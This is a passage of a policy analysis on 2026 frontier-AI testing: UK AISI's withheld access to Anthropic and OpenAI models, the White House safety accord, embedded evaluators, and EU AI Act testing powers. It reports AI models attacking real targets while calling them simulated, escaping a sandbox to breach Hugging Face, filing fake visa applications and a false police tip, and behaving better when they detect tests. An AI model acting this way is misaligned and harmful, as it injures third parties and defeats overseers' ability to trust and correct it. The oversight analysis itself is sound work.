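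About a week later, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not tested the model before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access to it. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the newspaper's sources said the decision to withhold the model had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a British fear that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models.

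OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after AISI had tested it. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities "critical". Two days earlier, another American developer had released Mythos 5.1, which was built partly for cyber security, without giving AISI access to it.

The Cabinet Office responded to the news about Mythos 5.1 by saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". That may have been accurate, but it did not address the missing model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access. The public learned through journalists' enquiries that a national institute had missed a model, as had happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. AISI criticised models it had tested more readily than it complained about not receiving one.

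### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The American official justified the request "because they're American companies" and described it as existing policy for every new frontier model.

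Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) wrote that the request covered these models too, and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit.

The delay that the White House had asked for can amount to a ban for an institute that tests models before release. The June executive order gives American agencies up to 30 days with a model, and AISI's full programme of tests can take another month. A developer accommodating both would have to hold back a finished model for about two months, while one that launched as soon as the American review ended would leave AISI no time to test.

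The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary of the story carried by The Straits Times, said that American developers could now give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributed the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister. Butcher listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again. Politico had mentioned only the first two, so it is unclear whether officials ever asked Google to withhold anything.

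Both accounts of the reversal rest on the Telegraph, and neither names a model that AISI received as a result. AISI publishes no register of the models it is given, so its access has to be pieced together from news reports, company documents and its own publications:

| Model | Release | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Tested in July with cyber filters off |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None before release |
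| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none before American testing |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Before December | Tested with safeguards off, results published on 1 December |

The 22 September entry is the least certain. Kelly relied on Politico for the claim that the request covered those three models, and neither company confirmed it. By late October the AI Security Institute (AISI) had published no separate post on any of them, or on Mythos 5.1. That proves little, because AISI has never published reports on all the models it tests.

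UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, still based its warnings on pre-deployment testing. Some of that testing may have taken place before September, so the post does not show how fully AISI had regained access.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

American policy is the explanation with the most direct support. A senior official stated the policy, and a British official confirmed the request. Anthropic also withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, as would be expected if Washington was controlling exports of the model rather than if the company was singling out AISI. The request also covered OpenAI, whose model had accounted for only two of the 19 actions in the August report. Access reportedly returned when the White House changed its position.

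Anthropic had good reason to comply with even an informal request. The Commerce Department had shut down its two best models in June. On the day Mythos 5.1 came out, Lutnick told Axios that the government trusted Anthropic because it had "done what we asked", according to the blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026). Two days later, a Pentagon official repeated that the company was a supply chain risk. A developer in that position would probably avoid sending a powerful cyber model abroad against the government's wishes.

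The policy explanation has two weaknesses. First, Butcher writes that the White House's request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the model's release, and none of these accounts gives the date officials made it. Second, if the White House applied the policy to every new frontier model, it is unclear why AISI could test Astra early. American testers may have finished with Astra first, since the same blog post lists the government among its earliest testers. But the government had also worked with Anthropic on the life sciences access programme for Mythos 5.1, so it was presumably familiar with that model before its release too.

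Anthropic might have decided on its own to start with American customers. It was releasing a model with relaxed safeguards through a new system for vetting users, and may have found it simpler to run that system in one country first. It might also have guessed what officials wanted without being asked. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, so its reasons are not on record. Even if it was following a request, it still chose to comply, so the policy and the company's caution would both have played a part.

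A pause in AISI's own cyber testing may have contributed. AISI disclosed in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, that it had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and was only then resuming most of its work. Mythos 5.1 was built partly for cyber security, so AISI might have been unable to run the most relevant tests when the model was released. But the pause did not stop AISI from testing Astra, and it would not explain why AISI could not at least examine Mythos 5.1's abilities in biology.

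Finally, Anthropic might have been reacting to the August report. The main evidence is that most of the bad behaviour came from Anthropic's model and Anthropic withheld its next one, while OpenAI, which fared much better in the report, shared Astra. The timing is very weak evidence. AISI published critical findings about developers' models on 21 July, 4 August and 28 September, so almost any loss of access that autumn would have come within a few weeks of such findings.

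Several facts count against retaliation. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents before AISI did. On 9 September, in an assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic said it planned to examine the AISI transcripts as well, and in October it published a severe assessment of its own model. A company that wanted to punish AISI for publishing would have had little reason to draw more attention to the findings. Anthropic may still have been privately irritated, but there is no direct evidence of it.

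The July incident could also have affected access without anyone wanting to punish AISI. An agent AISI was responsible for had attacked strangers while nobody was watching it, and a developer could reasonably hesitate to hand over a more capable cyber model until AISI had improved its security. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that American officials were weighing cyber risks after a series of such incidents, so they could have had the same concern. This would be a reaction to poor security, which AISI can fix, and would have little to do with its candour. But outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from punishment for candour, because they learned about the poor security from AISI's own disclosures.

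A few documents would settle much of this:

- The text and date of the White House request. If officials made it before 1 September, policy becomes by far the likeliest cause.
- The correspondence between AISI and Anthropic about Mythos 5.1, which would show whether AISI asked for the model and what reason the company gave.
- A list of any foreign organisations that received the model early. If a comparable body in another country did, the restriction was not a general one.
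- The terms on which Anthropic shared models after October. If it offered less testing time than before, or kept safeguards on, while OpenAI restored its usual terms, the case for a grudge would be stronger.

On the public evidence, American policy probably explains most of the loss, with Anthropic's own caution as a contributing cause.

### What AISI published afterwards

AISI kept publishing after losing access. On 28 September, four days after Politico revealed the White House request, it published a post on GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In these attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. OpenAI had described Astra in its safety documentation as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor. Both findings could be true, because a model can refuse more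 harmful requests from users and still exceed its instructions more often when it works alone.

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate reports on the July incident. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examined why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. The researchers rebuilt the original test as a simulation, watched what the model did, and questioned it about what it was allowed to do. The accompanying paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), reported that the model's written reasoning frequently described its targets as part of the simulation and gave invalid grounds for this. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was particularly prominent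 in Mythos 5.

The obvious defence for a developer whose model misbehaves in a test is that the model thought it was a game. In August AISI left that defence open, calling its evidence on the point mixed. In October Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. AISI's position was therefore less favourable to Anthropic after the dispute over access than before it.

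Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) judged Mythos 5's behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), which described overreach and dishonesty. Both reports found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the reports differ on why newer models behaved better. Developers may have trained the newer models better, or those models may have been more aware that they were being evaluated. Improvements from better training should carry over to ordinary use, but a model that behaves well because it detects a test could behave worse when it detects none. Any developer would prefer to give its customers the first explanation, which is a good reason to want a second opinion from someone with no commercial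 interest in the answer.

On 1 December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every completed run. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168. The models had their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in AISI's set-up, which the institute again disclosed itself, gave them more access at the start than intended. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "critical" rating for both models.

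The next day, AISI published a less specific but arguably more worrying post on monitoring. Developers commonly monitor an AI system by having another one review its actions and written reasoning. AISI concluded that several properties that make this possible are weakening, and that good oversight is especially important because developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

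### Would a frightened tester have published these?

The publications differ in how much they reveal about AISI's independence. The August report named two companies that controlled access to AISI's next models, but so many outsiders already knew about the incident that staying silent would have been risky. The October report was harsher, but by then the White House had reportedly restored access, and Anthropic published its own criticism the same day. The December cyber result was alarming for others but not especially awkward for OpenAI, which had already given its models the highest danger rating and may not mind customers knowing how capable they are.

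AISI's post of 28 September is the best evidence of its candour. Nobody outside AISI had been harmed, so nothing forced the institute to publish. The finding was unfavourable to OpenAI, concerned a model the company had recently launched, and came out while AISI's access to its next models was in doubt. A tester preoccupied with keeping a developer's goodwill would probably have waited. OpenAI seems to have tolerated the post, because AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, which requires the developer's cooperation.

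AISI criticised two developers whose consent it needed, which makes it harder to argue that dependence on consent silences every tester. CAISI's harsh report of 2025 was about a developer whose consent it did not need. AISI's size, its reputation and a minister willing to lobby Washington for it might make it easier for the institute to be candid, but a smaller institute would not have these advantages. AISI also has no duty to promote the companies whose models it tests.

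But published reports can't show what an institute held back. Suppose one institute makes 20 serious findings in a year and publishes them all, while another makes 25 and suppresses the five that developers would dislike most. Readers would see 20 findings from each and probably consider both institutes equally frank. AISI's publications show that it sometimes criticises developers, but they can't show that it has never dropped a finding, softened one or decided against a test because of how a company might react.

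The Gujarat researchers measured how often auditors lied by sending other engineers to repeat the readings. Nobody has done the same for AISI. It planned to have METR independently review the July incident, and that review could check whether the August report was complete. But the incident was already public, and a tester is least likely to have hidden something in a case it invited outsiders to examine. A better check would cover all of AISI's tests, including those that never led to a report.

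### Access that a foreign government can end

In September 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's consent turned out to depend partly on the White House. AISI could have faced the same request even if it had published only praise for both companies. Working with several developers gives it little protection, because the leading ones are American and a single request from Washington could cover them all.

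The risk of political interference gives an institute more reason to be candid, because it has less to gain by staying quiet if it may lose its access anyway. If the earlier calculation about retaliation also includes a 20% chance, before each new test, that a foreign government ends the access for good, whatever the institute publishes, each later test is worth only 0.64 times as much as the one before, instead of 0.8. The value of future access then falls from 4 units to about 1.8, and the chance of retaliation below which publishing is the better choice rises from 25% to about 56%.

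This holds only if the foreign government ignores what the institute publishes. If American officials are more likely to block a tester that embarrasses American companies or contradicts the administration about which models are dangerous, AISI has to avoid upsetting them as well as the developers. British ministers might also ask AISI not to provoke Washington during trade talks or just after Washington has done Britain a favour. There is little sign of that so far. Narayan was due to give a speech the day after the reported reversal, arguing that AI companies must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves, and AISI's critical report on Mythos 5 came out 11 days later.

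AISI regained access through diplomacy, and the White House could withdraw it again in the same way. A British law could require a company that does business in Britain to submit its models for testing, but it could not stop the US government from telling the company to refuse.

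## September to November 2026: joint commitments and assessors inside the companies

A joint promise by many developers could make testers less dependent on any one of them, without a new law. If every leading company has agreed to outside testing, a company that shuts out a tester for criticizing it breaks a public promise while its rivals keep theirs, and the tester can still examine the rivals' models. The earlier calculation suggested that, with five equal developers, an institute should publish its findings even if it is sure to lose access to one. This works only if the companies promise to admit a tester they cannot simply replace, and if they are unlikely to withdraw at the same time.

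### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after Politico revealed the request to keep new models from AISI, President Trump signed a safety pact at the White House with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign the pact.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the pact the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The date, the six companies and the terms match, so both names refer to the same document. Londoño (2026), who had earlier criticised the government's informal control over releases,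 welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered.

The text runs to about a page. Each company committed itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
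- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The promise of outside assessment is firmer than the one made at Seoul in 2024, when companies agreed only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". But the auditor's task is to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", a test that a weak monitoring system could pass. Detailed accounts of the accord mention no duty to let anyone test a model before release, no role for AISI or CAISI, and no rule about who chooses the auditor or whether the public sees the findings.

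The accord does little to protect a critical tester. A company that disliked its auditor's report could hire a different auditor the next year and still keep its promise, because it promised only to have an auditor. The accord also would not help an institute if a company refused to let it test a model.

Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices they promised, and that these did not always work. OpenAI had disclosed in August that one of its models got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from their own staff months before that attack. The board committee may therefore be the most useful part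 of the accord, since it gives an assessor someone to go to when managers ignore a warning.

A company that withdrew from the accord would face no set penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mascellino (2026) adds in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements. None of these accounts describes a procedure for leaving.

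Leaving could still be risky, because the company would be breaking its word to a president whose Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. But that deterrent depends on what the administration wants at the time. Officials could overlook a favoured company's withdrawal, and a company that kept every promise in the accord could still fall out with the White House.

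The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. These meetings could raise standards, because a company that wants stricter audits can ask its rivals to accept them too. But the meetings could also make it easier for the companies to agree on less demanding audits.

Two signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and its text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks.

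### The incident-reporting demand of 9 October

On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them. An Anthropic model had also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide.

The next day, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had set up to oversee AI policy, told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair any harm. They called this "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

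The demand had little visible legal basis. The task force's leaders named no statute, set no deadline in days and did not say what would happen to a company that stayed silent. They referred to a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers, presumably the accord, but none of its four layers requires developers to report incidents to the government.

The task force did not adopt its charter until 15 October, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting where they adopted it, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, had yet to build the system through which companies would report.

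The demand is best understood as a warning. Companies had reason to heed it after what had happened to Anthropic in June, but a company that refused would not have broken any law the officials had cited.

Incident reports would make the government somewhat less dependent on pre-deployment tests, because officials would hear about dangerous behaviour that the tests had missed. But officials would still depend on the company to notice that behaviour. Anthropic discovered its incidents only in late September, more than four months after the first visa application. To investigate a report, an institute would again need the developer's permission to test the model.

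The government's arrangements for supervising the accord also give AISI little reassurance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He runs its working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked developers to withhold models from AISI.

### Why testers wanted to work inside the companies

Before the accord, Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised more demanding outside scrutiny. In September, Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the idea in general terms but did not make the same commitment.

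Some of the most serious risks arise before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on whether the company monitors its own AI agents and how staff respond to alarms.

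Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But its argument also shows a limit of the access that AISI and CAISI have sought. Even a guaranteed right to test every model two weeks before launch would not have let either institute examine the models that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still developing them.

An early attempt at such an investigation showed that assessors need more than access to the building. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining how its agents had behaved during the incident. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

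### METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to bank examiners who work permanently inside the banks they inspect. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

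OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each of them an agreed subject and sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and handling publication. The projects cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

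The published terms differ most in length and scope:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Some of its team |
| Length | Ongoing, as Amodei had promised | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Employee-like access | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
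| Company's influence on reports | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential material, requests for delay | Redaction of confidential material, requests for delay |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes broader work than the table suggests, throughout training, evaluation and internal use. The team will ask whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in practice inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

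Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job. Transluce staff will review the tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training and judge how well they capture bad behaviour. A favourable review would show that OpenAI has sound tests, but not that a particular model is safe. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that an evaluator examined. OpenAI could easily give customers a broader impression by announcing that Transluce had assessed its work.

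OpenAI's programme appears to fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, made the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. He also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge Altman had made on 12 September.

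If he is right, the joint commitment made it easier for OpenAI to offer less. The accord commits a company to one outside assessor but doesn't specify that assessor's access, so a company can meet it with a few short projects and appear to have kept its word. A more favourable explanation is that OpenAI, which called this a "first phase", may extend the access once the pilots have run.

### Who pays, and who can end the work

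Payment can create another kind of dependence. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish between evaluations that a company only agrees to and those it commissions and pays for. Paying the evaluator creates a conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator may still have to accept the company's restrictions on what it reports. Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create a full-service evaluation business, and a business that a developer helped create would find it harder to show that it was independent.

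METR is better placed than most to do without a developer's money. In August 2026 it reported raising funding commitments of around $71 million in six months. But only Anthropic can let METR inside the company, so METR may still worry about losing access.

No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to host these assessors indefinitely. Amodei made his commitment unilaterally, and Anthropic could reverse it the same way. OpenAI could let its pilots with Apollo and Transluce run out and not arrange more. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a critical report had influenced that decision.

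The comparison with bank examiners fails on this point, because a bank cannot remove its examiners for writing a report it dislikes. Charnock and colleagues cite banking, nuclear power and meat production as industries where outside inspectors already work on site, and for each they point to an American statute or regulation.

### Does deeper access make a tester more independent?

Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessors to depend less on what a company chooses to show them. An outsider testing a model through a remote connection has to ask for each document and may not know which ones exist. An embedded assessor can read the records, watch the systems operate and ask staff about anything unexpected. The paper recommends giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar work, and requiring the company to explain any refusal.

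Kalkar and colleagues are more worried. They argue that developers already largely control what evaluators examine, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. They think putting evaluators inside the company could make this control seem normal and encourage evaluations that serve developers rather than the public. They see the enthusiasm for embedded assessors as an early sign of capture.

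Both papers could be right, because they describe different kinds of dependence. An embedded assessor relies less on the company's account of events but has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. In the earlier example, publishing was worthwhile if the chance of retaliation was below 25%. If embedded access were worth twice as much as ordinary access and the value of the finding stayed the same, that threshold would fall to 12.5%. If deeper access also led to findings that were twice as important, the threshold would return to 25%.

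Publicity gives embedded assessors some protection. Anthropic announced that METR's staff would be there, so people would notice if they left. AISI's access had no such protection in September, when the public took about a week to learn that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. METR also works at both companies, so a quarrel with one would not end all its embedded work. But the quarrel could make METR cautious about both if METR believed that one company would take a quarrel with the other as a warning.

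The early record is encouraging, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI shut out an evaluator after unwelcome findings. In March, METR found several previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic invited it back with a larger team. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on research showing that, as training progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what users ask for. OpenAI then gave Apollo deeper access. But each company took part in the project, and Anthropic could repair the flaws METR found. Neither case shows what would happen if an assessor concluded that a company should delay a profitable model.

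The companies' finances made that question more pressing. That autumn, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu. A company raising money has good reason to invite respected assessors, because their presence reassures investors, but it also has more to lose from a bad report. Share analysts faced a similar problem, since companies about to issue shares were more likely to favour optimistic analysts.

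### The dispute over publication

Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November that tensions over publishing findings already threatened the independence of the embedded evaluations. The agreements suggest where the companies and assessors disagree. Anthropic gave METR broader rights to publish than it gave its other evaluators. OpenAI kept the right to ask for delays in publication. Apollo insisted on being able to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and called OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot.

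Anthropic's two levels of access could affect candour. An evaluator with limited rights may hope to get the access METR has, and so avoid offending Anthropic. The company could also give its most sensitive questions to evaluators who are less free to publish the answers. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, and it may have good reasons to share its most sensitive information with only a few people it trusts.

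Delays and redactions are sometimes necessary. If an assessor finds an unrepaired flaw in the system that contains a company's agents, publishing it immediately could help an attacker. But the company should not be able to use delays or redactions to hide embarrassing findings until after a launch. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors publish detailed reports at least every three months, keep editorial control, and tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

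### Terms that would protect a tester

Assessments should run for a fixed period, so that a developer cannot end one early because it dislikes a finding. Apollo and Transluce have agreed periods, but these are so short that OpenAI will have to decide soon after the first results whether to continue. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, which lets evaluators check whether a company has corrected the problems they found. A two-year contract that the company could end early only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality would give evaluators continuity and still protect the company.

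Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though narrow redactions are allowed. OpenAI's assessors can also publish independently, but their protection depends on how OpenAI uses its right to redact and how often it asks for delays. A maximum delay written into the contract would prevent a company from repeatedly asking for more time.

Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work comes closest to public notice of refusals. If OpenAI refuses it something important, Apollo should be able to tell readers how this affected its conclusions. AISI could go further without any new law by publishing a list of the models it asked to test and the date it received each one, unless it has already agreed to keep this confidential. Companies would then know that withholding a model would attract attention immediately.

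Kalkar and colleagues discuss paying for evaluations from a common fund, with someone other than the developer distributing the money. Auditors in the Gujarat trial received their fees in a similar way. No developer has announced a fund like this for embedded assessors. Such a fund would matter less to AISI and CAISI, which already have public budgets, than to private evaluators that lack donors like METR's.

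**Assignment by a third party.** Anthropic chose METR, and OpenAI chose all four of its assessors. Kalkar and colleagues propose a body to approve evaluators, but a company could still choose the most lenient one approved. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would suit AI less well because there are few capable evaluators and they specialise in different problems. A public body could instead match each assessment to an evaluator with the right skills and rotate the work where several qualify, but it would need the power to make developers accept its choice.

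## The European Union's legal right to test models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make developers accept a tester they did not choose. On that date it gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By early December, the Commission had asked companies only for information and had not announced a compulsory test.

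### The four powers

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models with advice from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission announced their appointment in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Their developers must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's executive order.

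The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out its powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

| Power | Trigger | Procedure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | The Commission needs documents or answers to judge whether a company is complying, or the Scientific Panel makes a justified request | The request gives its legal basis and purpose, lists what the company must supply and sets a deadline | A fine for failing to answer, or for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer |
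| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | The information already gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office consults a board of member states, and the Commission requests access, with reasons and a deadline | A fine for failing to give access |
| Require corrective measures (Article 93) | The company is not meeting its duties, an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, or the Commission otherwise finds a measure necessary | The Commission tells the company to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine for failing to act |
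| Impose fines (Article 101) | A company breaks the rules or fails in one of the ways above, intentionally or through negligence | The Commission sends its preliminary findings and hears the company's reply | Up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company that refuses a test faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's safety rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for refusals, 1% of turnover, but Article 101 contains no such limit. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for a company the size of Google's parent, Alphabet. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

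In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its legal powers if those are not sufficient. A company can also offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding. Much of the system will therefore still look like cooperation, but companies will know that the Commission could use its legal powers if they refuse.

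### What access includes

The Commission can specify the access it wants, under detailed rules that it adopted in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), whereas testers who rely on consent get what the developer decides to offer. It can ask for a model's source code and weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Its testers can have as much access as the company's own employees. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed and make the company turn off any logging of what the testers do.

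These rules would prevent some of the less visible ways for a developer to punish a tester, such as providing a slow connection or a limited version of the model. The regulation forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Active safeguards would arguably do so, though the regulation does not explicitly mention models with their safeguards turned off. The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during investigations, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). The regulation sets no minimum length for a test, so the Commission would have to demand enough time in each case.

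The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A company can object to an expert but cannot veto one. This is close to the system in the Gujarat trial, without the random draw. The check on recent contracts could make it harder to use some of the best-qualified evaluators, since METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The regulation does not automatically disqualify an expert with such a contract, so the Commission could decide that the expert's experience was worth the risk.

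### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The Commission's own evaluations are separate from those that developers arrange under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Christoph writes that Meta is the most prominent developer that has not signed, and that the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

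The Code asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company can do without outsiders for a particular risk in two situations:

- The new model is at least as safe in that respect as a suitable earlier model whose risk was acceptable.
- The company looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find one. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

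Both exceptions are reasonable, but they leave a lot to the company's judgement. The company itself compares the old and new models, and because qualified evaluators are scarce, it could search in good faith and still not find one. The Code also does not require the evaluator to be a public body, so a developer could hire a private firm and comply fully without letting AISI or the AI Office see the model before launch.

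The Code is more helpful to critical testers after launch. Signatories promise to give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules such as those on responsible disclosure. A company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. But it could still choose a different evaluator for its next model.

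### Can the Commission test a model before release?

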